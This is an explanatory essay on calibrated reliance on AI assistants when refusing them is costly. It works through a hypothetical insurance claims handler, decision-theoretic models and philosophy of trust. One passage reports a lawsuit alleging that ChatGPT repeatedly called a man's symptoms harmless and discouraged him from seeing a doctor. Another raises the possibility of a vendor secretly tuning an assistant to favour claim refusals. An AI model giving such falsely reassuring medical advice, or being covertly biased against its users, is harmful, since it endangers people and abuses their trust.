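# Can users calibrate their reliance on AI assistants when refusing them is costly?

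## What it means to calibrate reliance, and what refusing can cost

Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI assistant as much as its performance warrants, and no more. Researchers first worked out the idea for automated machinery, and developers of AI assistants now state it as an aim for their products. The idea seems to rest on the assumption that users can do without an assistant they doubt.

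In a hypothetical case, Ruth handles claims for an insurance company that requires her to open each one in an AI assistant, which summarises the file and recommends paying or refusing the claim. She has caught the assistant misreading policy exclusions, mostly in claims for water damage, and would rather read the files herself. She uses it despite her doubts because the company pays a monthly bonus based on how many files handlers process with it.

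### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on an assistant is to act on the assumption that its output or action is right. Reliance in this sense is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. When Ruth refuses a claim because the assistant recommended refusal, she relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. In an influential psychological account, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) traces how automation researchers adopted this account. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) kept the uncertainty and the vulnerability but let the attitude apply to any agent, including a machine, that might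 help a person reach a goal. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, so that the other party can betray the truster and not merely disappoint them, and they dispute whether a machine can be trusted in this way.

Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust in a given matter, whether or not anyone gives it. Visser and colleagues point out that some people will distrust even the most trustworthy model, and that people often trust an untrustworthy one. Mayer and his co-authors divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence towards the truster, and integrity. In later work on automation, a system's performance stands in for ability, and its process and purpose stand in for benevolence and integrity. Ruth can learn something about performance by checking old cases, but she has much less evidence about whether the vendor tuned the assistant to favour refusals.

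A user can also arrive at the right level of trust by luck. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, take from philosophy a distinction between well-grounded trust, which fits the trustee's real qualities, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If the vendor showed Ruth forged accuracy reports, her trust could be justified and still too high. If she guessed the right level, her trust would be well grounded but unjustified. It is mainly justification in this evidential sense that concerns Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*

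### From misuse and disuse to calibration

Calibration is how closely a user's estimate of an assistant's reliability matches its actual reliability on each task. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two mistakes that operators make with automated systems. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which operators often do after a run of false alarms. They defined use as voluntary, meaning that the operator decides when to switch the system on or off. They called it abuse when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance.

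Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches the system's capability, because too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Besides this calibration, their scheme, which Baltes and colleagues summarise, includes resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update halved the assistant's errors and Ruth's trust in it hardly changed, her trust would have low resolution. Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between systems and situations. Ruth's trust is fairly specific if she judges the assistant separately on water damage and car claims, and not at all specific if she has one opinion about "the AI".

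Early experiments seemed to support a close tie between trust and use. Muir and Moray (1996) observed that people used the automated systems they trusted and not the others. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators stopped using automation when their trust in it fell below their confidence in their own ability. But this pattern can only appear when operators are able to leave the automation off, so Ruth's use of the assistant reveals much less about her trust.

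People make the same two errors with medical advice from chatbots. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) illustrates overtrust with a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, and he entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism. This is one side's account of an extreme case. Undertrust often follows an error that the user has noticed. Ruth is at particular risk of it because she caught the assistant making a mistake about water damage, and she may begin to reject its good work on cars.

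### Over-reliance and under-reliance in numbers

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. Suppose Ruth handles 100 claims, 60 for cars and 40 for water damage. The assistant is right on 57 of the car claims and 23 of the water claims, or 80 in all. It recommends either paying or refusing each claim, so rejecting a right recommendation produces a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong one produces a right decision. Suppose also, generously, that Ruth always reaches the right answer when she reads a file in full.

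| What Ruth does | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects every recommendation | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Accepts 80 at random and rejects 20 (average result) | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Accepts all car recommendations and reads every water file | 3 | 0 | 97 |

When Ruth accepts 80 recommendations at random, her acceptance rate equals the assistant's overall accuracy, but she makes 32 mistakes, more than if she had accepted everything. When she reads the water files, she accepts 83 and makes 3 mistakes, because she knows where the assistant fails. She could not have learned this from its overall accuracy of 80%, which understates its accuracy on cars and greatly overstates it on water damage.

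Reading the files is a form of verification, which means checking an assistant's output before acting on it, and it takes time. Suppose Ruth's targets leave her time to read only 10 of the 40 water files, and she accepts the recommendations for the other 30 without reading the files. On average, she will then accept about 16 wrong recommendations across all 100 claims. Her beliefs about the assistant are as accurate as before, so a user can be well calibrated and still over-rely.

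Making users more suspicious across the board does not help much either, because lower trust reduces reliance on right output as well as wrong output. Visser and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a system on a given occasion. They propose treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can hope for good results from a system and stay vigilant towards it. That describes Ruth rather well, but they concede that few empirical studies have tested the two-dimensional view.

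### Four decisions under one word

The word "reliance" runs together four decisions, and in Ruth's office different people make them.

- Whether to use AI at all. The company has settled this, and Ruth can only refuse and take the consequences.
- Which assistant to use. The company picked the vendor, so Ruth cannot move to a product that reads exclusions better.
- Which tasks to give it. Every claim must go through the assistant, but Ruth may still write her own letters to customers.
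- Whether to accept a particular output. Ruth can overrule a recommendation, provided she has time to find out that it is wrong.

Ruth needs different information for each decision. To decide whether to use AI at all, she would compare her work with the assistant to her work without it. To choose between assistants, she needs each product's error rate on the same sort of claim. To divide up the tasks, she needs error rates for each kind of task. To judge a single recommendation, she needs some sign, in the file or in the answer, that it is wrong.

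Evidence about one decision does not necessarily apply to another, and research on programmers shows how easily the two are confused. Baltes and colleagues examined work on coding assistants, some of it co-authored by people at companies that gain from wider adoption. They found articles that measured trust by adoption of the tool or by the share of generated code that developers accepted. Adoption reflects the decision to use AI, or a particular product, while acceptance reflects decisions about particular outputs. Neither is an attitude like trust, and time pressure or the nature of the task can change a programmer's acceptance rate without changing their trust.

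The same article notes that many developers adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. They may do so voluntarily, since a programmer can think a tool unreliable and still find it useful for code that is quick to test. The number of users is therefore poor evidence of trust.

### What refusing costs

Exclusion cost is the work, services, income, standing or contact with others that a person loses by refusing AI. Its size depends largely on whether there is a human alternative, meaning a way to get the same service or do the same job without AI. The cost has three main sources.

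- A mandate is an institution's requirement to use AI, which may be explicit or may sit inside targets and service channels.
- A switching cost is what a user loses or spends in moving from one assistant to another, such as a history of saved work and instructions.
- A network effect is the change in the value of using something, or in the cost of not using it, as more people use it.

Ruth faces a mandate with a target. If her colleagues began to pass files to one another only through the assistant, a network effect would make working without it even harder. Switching costs instead affect the choice between assistants, so they would matter more to her employer, who could change vendors, than to Ruth, who could not. Any of these can produce lock-in, where a person stays with a product or technology because they would lose more than they gained by leaving. A person may be locked in to a single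 provider or to AI as a whole.

Let *V* be the value to Ruth of working with the assistant instead of without it, before counting any penalty for refusing, and let *E* be her exclusion cost. If refusing carried no penalty, she would use the assistant when *V* > 0. With the penalty, she uses it when *V* + *E* > 0. Suppose the assistant makes extra work for her that she values at £40 a month, so *V* = −40, and refusing would lose her a £100 bonus, so *E* = 100. The sum is +60, so she uses it. Her employer's log would look the same if the assistant saved her £40 worth of work. The larger *E* is, the less her employer can infer from her continued use about what she thinks of the tool.

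People can also feel pressure to use AI because the human alternative is weak, even if no one demands that they use it. Yarza Navarro-Schär observes that barriers to health care give people more reason to ask a chatbot medical questions, and singles out older people, who often have such questions. A patient who cannot get an appointment may judge the chatbot's reliability correctly and still consult it.

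None of these costs directly requires anyone to believe an output, but they can indirectly affect whether someone does, as the shortage of reading time did in Ruth's case.

### What developers say they want

Developers have also adopted the aim of calibrated trust, though they describe it in their own terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and conduct that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. It compares dependence on AI with dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, whose information people often cannot easily verify. It says such dependence can be healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to that reliability. The stated aim is for human trust in AI to be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

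Their test for individual users is whether the person "would endorse" the reliance "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case depending on Claude for it is fine. The test is harder to apply to Ruth, who might well endorse using the assistant, given the bonus, but object to the bonus being tied to its use.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT. Its section on honesty starts from the idea that "trust is earned", and a later passage tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, hedging improves only wrong answers, so hedging everything is no solution. That wording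 dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents.

OpenAI writes in the 2025 text that it gives wide latitude to developers who build products on its models, partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose ground in an open market. That expectation depends on someone being able to refuse a product and leave. In Ruth's case, that person is her employer, who does not read the files.

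Some hold that a person in Ruth's position can still match her reliance to the assistant's reliability, because she can judge tasks and outputs even where she cannot refuse the tool. Others reply that reliance without a choice is not trust, whatever its level, or that the burden should fall on the providers and governments with power over the assistant's reliability and the consequences of refusal. Other proposals aim to reduce the harm of going without AI, by protecting people who refuse it or by widening access for people who cannot afford it.

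## The view that calibration still works when refusal is costly

Ruth's bonus gives her a reason to use the assistant, but it is not evidence that the assistant reads policy exclusions correctly. Those who hold that calibration survives pressure rely on this difference. The bonus does not change how often the assistant is right about water damage. Whether Ruth should use it depends on both its reliability and what she would lose by refusing. She can therefore be right to use a tool she rightly considers poor, without first raising her opinion of it.

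People may follow advice without fully trusting its source, whether that source is a person or an AI system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that it is still best to follow the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

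Ruth cannot decline the tool, but her accurate belief can still guide how she uses it. Lawyers already have a rule of this sort. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 makes the amount of checking depend on the AI tool and the task. A lawyer may check less where earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Lawyers would presumably owe the same checks whether they chose the tool or their firm imposed it.

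### A model of using, checking and refusing

The following model is a simplified illustration with made-up numbers. An assistant's output is right with probability *p*. A user who acts on it gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Refusing costs *C*, the exclusion cost for a single output. Checking costs *v* and catches a share *d* of the wrong outputs. A user who catches an error discards the output with no further gain or loss, and checking never leads them to reject a right output.

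| What the user does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Uses the output unchecked | *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Checks the output, then uses it unless the check finds an error | *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *v* |
| Refuses | −*C* |

Unchecked use beats refusal when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L* − *C*, so the condition is

*p* > (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*).

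Suppose a correct output gains the user *G* = 10 and a wrong one loses them *L* = 40. When refusal is free, an assistant has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth using unchecked. An exclusion cost of *C* = 20 lowers that threshold to 40%. Once *C* reaches *L*, the threshold is zero, and refusing is not justified however much the user doubts the output.

To compare checking with not checking, suppose the user has already decided to use the assistant. A check costs *v* every time. It saves *L* whenever the output is wrong and the check catches it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Checking is therefore better when

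(1 − *p*)*dL* > *v*.

*C* does not appear in this condition, because someone who uses the assistant avoids the exclusion cost whether they check or not. The condition still depends on *p*, so a user who cannot reasonably refuse the assistant needs to know how reliable it is.

### What calibration is worth

Let *p* be 0.6, close to the assistant's record on Ruth's water claims (23 of 40 right), and let *d* be 0.8. Unchecked use then yields an average of 6 − 16 = −10. Checking raises that average by 0.4 × 0.8 × 40 = 12.8, minus *v* for the check itself, so checked use yields 0.8 if *v* is 2 and −12.2 if *v* is 15.

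Suppose a colleague of Ruth's believes *p* is 0.95, perhaps because she judges water claims by the assistant's record on cars. She might also have got the belief from advertising. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead people to over-trust an AI agent and stop verifying its work. The colleague expects a check to save only 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6, so she skips it even when it costs 2.

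| Cost of refusing, *C* | Cost of checking, *v* | Calibrated user (believes 0.6) | Overconfident user (believes 0.95) | Loss from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Checks: 0.8 | Uses unchecked: −10 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 15 | Refuses: 0 | Uses unchecked: −10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | Checks: 0.8 | Uses unchecked: −10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 15 | Uses unchecked: −10 | Uses unchecked: −10 | 0 |

When the cost of checking is low, overconfidence costs 10.8 whether or not refusal is free, because a calibrated user would check the output and use it in either case. When refusing costs 20 and checking costs 15, both users accept the output unchecked, so the calibrated user does no better than her overconfident colleague, though she would refuse the output if refusal were free.

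Even then, a calibrated user does somewhat better than an overly suspicious one. A user who believed *p* was 0.2 would expect −30 from unchecked use, −20 from refusal and −19.4 from checking. She would therefore check and get −12.2, which is 2.2 worse than the other two users.

With these numbers, too much trust is worse than too little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar asymmetry from a model in which a worker decides how long to spend checking a draft. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. A calibrated worker should check whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If errors are common enough, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the time lost later is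 included. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

Lijo also tested the prediction by having an AI model review briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, since the reviewer was a model with the costs written into its prompt.

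### When checking or choosing tasks still helps

Checking can become too expensive to be the best option at any level of reliability. In a model of how people read AI-assisted research, *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a cost of verification above which readers should only ever ignore the AI's output or trust it. The corresponding limit in the model above is easy to find. A check helps most at the reliability where unchecked use and refusal are equally good, which is (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*). Putting that value of *p* into the checking condition shows that checking can be the best option only if

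*v* < *dL*(*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*),

as long as *C* is no larger than *L*. The limit is 6.4 when refusal is free and 19.2 when refusing costs 20.

An exclusion cost therefore makes checking worthwhile in more situations, because users who can't refuse freely have to find errors rather than easily avoid them by refusing. With *C* = 20 and *v* = 15, checking is best when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.53. The 0.6 in the example is just above this range.

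Checking can still be worthwhile if the tasks differ. Suppose 0.6 is the average of two equally common kinds of task, and the assistant is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 30% on the second. Accepting everything unchecked yields 5 on the first kind and −25 on the second, or −10 on average. But a check on the second kind saves 0.7 × 0.8 × 40 = 22.4, which is more than its cost of 15. A user who checks only those tasks gets −17.6 on them and −6.3 overall. Telling the two kinds apart therefore gains her 3.7 per output, at the same costs that made calibration look useless before. If she could instead keep the second kind away from the assistant at a cost of 12 each, she would get −3.5 overall.

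Calibration stops being useful only when refusing, checking and choosing among tasks are each too burdensome. An employer can unintentionally cause this by setting a target that penalises refusal and leaves no time to read the output. Evidence is needed on whether the actual losses from exclusion are anywhere near the losses from bad output, and whether pressure makes people check less carefully than assumed in the model.

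A user in that position may also lose the calibration she has. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes in its simulation that people learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its output, and that unchecked use gives them a noisier, optimistically biased signal. If Ruth never reads a water file, she will not find out that an update has made the assistant worse. Confirming high reliability also takes a lot of checking. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, a worker would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

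### If rejecting an output is costly too

The model makes an important favorable assumption, that a user can discard a wrong output without having to do any more work. This is rarely true. Ruth, for example, still has to decide the claim. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the closest published model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the whole task by hand, which reduces the benefit of finding errors.

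In the illustration above, if correcting a caught error costs *r*, the condition for checking becomes (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*) > *v*. This *r* can include the exclusion cost. Suppose Ruth's company decided that a claim did not count towards her bonus if she overruled the assistant. She would then lose *C* every time she rejected an output, and checking would be worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *C*) > *v*. With *C* = 20, a check would still save 6.4, against a cost of 2. Above *C* = 33.75, it would save less than it cost, so a calibrated Ruth would stop looking for errors.

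The argument that users can calibrate under pressure therefore holds only if they are free to overrule particular outputs, though they need not be free to refuse the tool. Staff who are required to open an assistant still have plenty of room to decide which of its outputs to rely on, but they may have very little if the company penalises them for disagreeing with it.

Huang and his co-authors also let the worker misjudge the AI. Overestimating it leads to more delegation and widens the range of cases in which AI makes the worker's output worse for the institution. Underestimating it leads to more manual work, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI. They find that small changes in a worker's abilities can abruptly change behaviour. A small improvement in the ability to check can make the worker switch from manual work to delegating and checking, while a small drop in efficiency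 at doing the task by hand can make them switch to delegating without checking.

### Formal definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of defining appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, in which people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and co-authors' definitions. The remaining two looked at whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. All three approaches classify decisions by which answers were right, so none accounts for what a person loses by declining the advice.

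Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the advice changed their answers. Their measure has two parts.

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

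In a test of the measure, 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to a correct answer in about 30% of the relevant cases and kept their own correct answer in about 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rate of switching to a correct answer rose to about 39%, while the rate of keeping a correct answer did not change significantly.

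They count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. Neither group achieved this. Ruth couldn't either, because by assumption she would be right on all 100 claims if she read every file. If she reads only the 40 water files, she gets 97 claims right with less than half the reading. That might well be the better choice, but a definition based on accuracy alone ignores the time she saves.

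In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this, and under-relies if it is lower.

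One could extend this definition to costly refusal by subtracting the exclusion cost, *C*, from the payoff whenever someone follows their own judgement. The appropriate level of reliance would then rise with *C*. If *C* were large enough, the appropriate level would be 100%, and nobody would count as over-relying, however many wrong outputs they accepted. This describes Ruth's incentives correctly, but it would be a perverse way to judge whether her company was using AI well.

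Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. In the last row of the table above, the calibrated user has the best strategy available to her, yet she accepts a wrong output 40% of the time. Over-reliance in the ordinary sense of accepting wrong output is judged by outcomes, and an exclusion cost does not excuse it.

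### Knowing how often an assistant errs, but not when

Critics can object that reliability is an average, so Ruth cannot use it to identify which claim the assistant has got wrong. That is why accepting 80 recommendations at random gave her an average of only 68 right decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), calculate how much the accuracy of decisions depends on telling good advice from bad. Someone who follows 70% of the recommendations of an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions can be right on anywhere from 40% to 100% of them. If they cannot tell good advice from bad, they will average 58%.

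There is also evidence that people lose more by following AI in the wrong cases than by following it too often or too rarely overall. Guo and co-authors divide the gap between actual and ideal performance into these two parts, which they call discrimination loss and reliance loss. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

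This is a strong objection to any version of calibration that stops at the right overall level of trust, but a much weaker one to calibration by task, under which Ruth should read the water files and leave most of the car files alone. She does not need to know in advance which water claims are wrong, because she reads the files to find that out. In the model, she uses *p* to decide whether to look, and *d* is her chance of finding the error if there is one.

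General information about accuracy may even help people discriminate. Guo and co-authors reanalysed another experiment, by Lai and Tan, in which people also tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words it had weighed. This is weak evidence, though, because the AI was so much better than the participants that their own judgement could add little.

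This reply depends on *d*, which may be far below 0.8. To illustrate their model, Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician was right on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 36.8%. The fitted chance of catching an AI error was about 9%. If *d* were that low in the example above, a check would save only about 1.5, so it would not be worth even a cost of 2.

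Fok and Weld argue that *d* and *v* depend mostly on the task. Someone deciding whether a maze has a way out can quickly check an AI's answer if it draws the path, but would otherwise have to solve the maze. They list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers in which an AI explained its advice. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence scores had worked without any explanation. They think most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

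If errors are random and nobody can detect them, users can judge an AI only by its average reliability. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should then always follow an AI that is better than they are on average, and never follow one that is worse. An exclusion cost lowers the reliability threshold for following an AI. A calibrated user can still tell whether an assistant meets that threshold, unless *C* has lowered it to zero.

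### The cost of refusing is someone's choice

The other objection is that the model treats *C* as fixed, although somebody at Ruth's company designed the bonus and could have designed it differently. Advising Ruth on how best to respond skips over that design decision, which is the one that most needs defending, and might even make it look reasonable.

Defenders of calibration can agree that nothing in the model justifies *C*, but add that working out the harm *C* does requires an accurate value of *p*. An exclusion cost of 20 lowers a calibrated user's payoff from 0 to −10 when checking costs 15, because she would otherwise have refused. It does her no harm when checking costs 2, because she would have used the assistant anyway. The overconfident colleague gets −10 in every case and would not notice the difference, so her testimony would be weak evidence against the bonus.

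But this reply does not address the fact that the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers from an error. In Lijo's model, too, someone else often bears the loss from undetected errors. Suppose that when the assistant wrongly refuses a claim, Ruth bears only 5 of the loss of 40, and the customer and the company bear the rest. A check then saves her 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6, but she loses 2 by making it, so she skips it. The check would have saved 12.8 across all three parties. Her beliefs are accurate and her choice is rational, so better calibration would not change it.

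Huang and co-authors draw this distinction by giving the worker and the institution separate payoffs. They show that AI can lower the quality of work even when workers have accurate beliefs and choose rationally, since workers who are poor at checking may delegate too much. A more capable AI can make this worse by leading them to delegate even more. In their model, when an institution can observe checking and pays for it, workers check more, and fewer of them do worse with AI than without it. Ruth's company, which pays her per file processed, could instead pay her for reading the files.

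## The view that reliance without a choice is not trust

Paying Ruth to read the files would improve her decisions, but she would still be using an assistant she doubts, because refusing it costs her money. One philosophical objection is that if Ruth has no real choice, she is not trusting the assistant at all, so it makes no sense to ask whether she trusts it too much or too little.

The objection could mean that nobody can trust someone they are unable to refuse. It could also mean only that being unable to refuse someone is never a reason to trust them, though there may be other reasons. The second claim is more modest and has better arguments for it.

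### Betrayal and disappointment

Many accounts of trust begin with a test from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People who let us down betray us if we trusted them, but only disappoint us if we relied on them without trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which we can rely on but which does not betray us when it breaks. Baier thought the difference lay in the motive we count on, which is goodwill when we trust people but can be selfishness or habit when we only rely on them. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without assuming they wish us well. Conversely, a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

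In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Richard Holton distinguished trust from mere reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. In his view, to trust someone is to rely on them while treating them as a responsible person, whom it would make sense to resent or thank. Holton called this attitude the participant stance, following P. F. Strawson. It includes a readiness to feel betrayed, which the trickster lacks.

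If the assistant misreads another policy exclusion, Ruth will be annoyed, but she will hardly feel betrayed by software. She might feel betrayed by the vendor if she learned that it had secretly tuned the assistant to favour refusals. Her bonus affects neither reaction, so Baier's test alone does not show that pressure rules out trust.

On Holton's account, a person can trust others to do something without believing that they will do it. His best-known example is the trust circle, a drama-class exercise in which one person stands in the middle of a group with her eyes closed and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them, perhaps to build trust within the group, even if she is very unsure that they will catch her.

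Suppose the teacher fails any student who refuses to fall. A student who doubts the group falls anyway to save her grade, and she would feel betrayed if they let her hit the floor. She is relying on people she regards as responsible, so by Holton's account she seems to trust them, even though she would have refused if her grade were not at stake. If so, pressure is compatible with trust and can even lead to it.

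It is harder to describe Ruth as trusting without believing, because people who do that usually hope their trust will do some good. The encyclopedia describes parents who lend a teenager the family car, half expecting it to be misused but hoping to encourage more responsible behaviour. Ruth can't hope to make the assistant more conscientious by relying on it.

### Hieronymi's argument

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, agrees with Holton that trust is reliance from the participant stance, but argues that full trust also includes a belief. She thinks either of two things may happen when the person in the circle hesitates.

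The person may conclude that the others will catch her. If she is still afraid, she can dismiss the fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark, and fall. Or she may remain in doubt and fall anyway because she has another reason to, such as the good of the group. Her fear is then reasonable, and the other reason can outweigh it but can't show that it is mistaken. Hieronymi calls the first case full-fledged trust and the second entrusting, which means putting something in another's hands while doubting that they will do right by it.

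Her argument about the reasons for trust has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To trust someone fully to do something includes believing that they will do it.
2. People can believe something only for reasons that they take to bear on whether it is true.
3. The fact that trusting someone would be useful, valuable or required does not bear on whether they will do the thing.
4. So nobody can fully trust someone for the reason that trust would be useful, valuable or required. Such facts can only be reasons for acting, including for entrusting something to the person.

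In support of the first premise, Hieronymi imagines telling someone a secret. In one version she is confident that they will keep it. In the other she has doubts but tells them anyway, perhaps to build trust or because she has "no better alternative". If they reveal the secret, they betray her in both versions, but in the first they also break her faith in them. In the second she had less trust for them to betray. If they keep the secret but learn that she doubted them, they may well feel that she didn't trust them.

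*The Practical Rationality of Trust* uses a similar reaction in discussing another of Holton's examples. A shopkeeper has hired a man with a recent conviction for petty theft, and must decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. If she did so while making plain that she expected him to steal, he could resent her suspicion even if he admitted that she had grounds for it. He would have no cause for resentment if she trusted him with the till, so leaving him in charge of it is not enough for trust.

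The second premise matters most for AI. Hieronymi explains it by asking which question a reason helps to settle. If Ruth finds convincing evidence that a claim falls under an exclusion, she has settled whether it does, and so she believes that it does. If she is convinced only that believing this would be convenient, she has settled a different question, whether the belief would be convenient. She may wish she had the belief, but she does not yet have it.

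The difference is clearest when someone asks us to take their word. In Hieronymi's example, a friend is accused of an important mistake and says she is innocent. If we doubt her, we can give her the benefit of the doubt and act as though she were innocent. But she wants us to believe her, and we cannot make ourselves do that just to preserve the friendship. Holton thought we could decide to trust her to speak honestly and knowledgeably, and would then come to believe her. Hieronymi replies that we would know our belief came from something unrelated to whether it was true, and that a rational person who realises this will lose the belief.

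### What Ruth's bonus gives her a reason to do

This argument applies to an exclusion cost because the cost is a reason to use an assistant but not a reason to believe it. If Ruth's company pays her to use the assistant's summary of a file, the payment can justify giving the summary at most the benefit of the doubt, as with the accused friend, however large the payment is. If the payment is her only reason for relying on the summary, she is entrusting the claim to the assistant.

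But Ruth also knows that the assistant is nearly always right about cars, and she would probably accept most of its car recommendations without a bonus. She lacks that confidence in it on water damage, where she accepts many recommendations only because she is short of time. Hieronymi holds that people trust less the more they need other reasons to make up for a lack of confidence. By that measure, Ruth may be close to entrusting when she handles a burst pipe and far from it when she handles a dented bumper, though the company compels her to use the assistant for both.

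A mandate to use a tool therefore doesn't imply that everyone under it relies on the tool against their better judgement. Some of Ruth's colleagues may use the assistant because they think highly of it, and would still use it if the company made it optional.

Hieronymi admits that ordinary speech does not settle the matter in her favour. On the looser notion, which she calls liberal, people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. Someone who hands a precious thing to a person they doubt therefore trusts that person a great deal, and any reason for taking the risk, including a bonus, is a reason for trusting. Her own "purist's" notion measures trust by the strength of the belief. She presents it as a refinement of the everyday idea and makes a good case for it, but a reader who keeps the liberal notion can consistently reject her conclusion.

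In *Trust and Will*, Hinchman (2017) rejects the view that trust is the kind of commitment that belief involves. He argues that trust must respond to evidence that someone is untrustworthy, but does not require a judgement that they are trustworthy. On this account, a newcomer to Ruth's office with no evidence either way could trust the vendor. The account would make little difference to Ruth, who already has evidence against the assistant on water damage. The bonus would still not give her a reason to trust the assistant, because it does not answer that evidence.

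### The dispute over having no choice but to trust

Hieronymi's conclusion is about reasons, but some philosophers have asked more directly whether trust needs a choice. *A Free Choice to Trust* starts from everyday situations that seem to call for trust, such as boarding a bus, depositing a cheque or buying food from a street vendor. It cites the philosophers Onora O'Neill, who thinks we may often have no choice but to trust in such cases, and Philip Pettit, who thinks we may have no option but to show trust. The essay is about whether this is really trust, and its subtitle, which refers to "the Necessary Requirement for Freedom of Choice in Interpersonal Trust", indicates that it is not.

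O'Neill's position is more guarded than that summary suggests. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) says that at some point we just have to trust, because no chain of guarantees is complete. Auditors can check accounts and examiners can check students, but someone then has to rely on the auditors and examiners. It doesn't follow that anyone has to trust a particular auditor, let alone the only water company in town.

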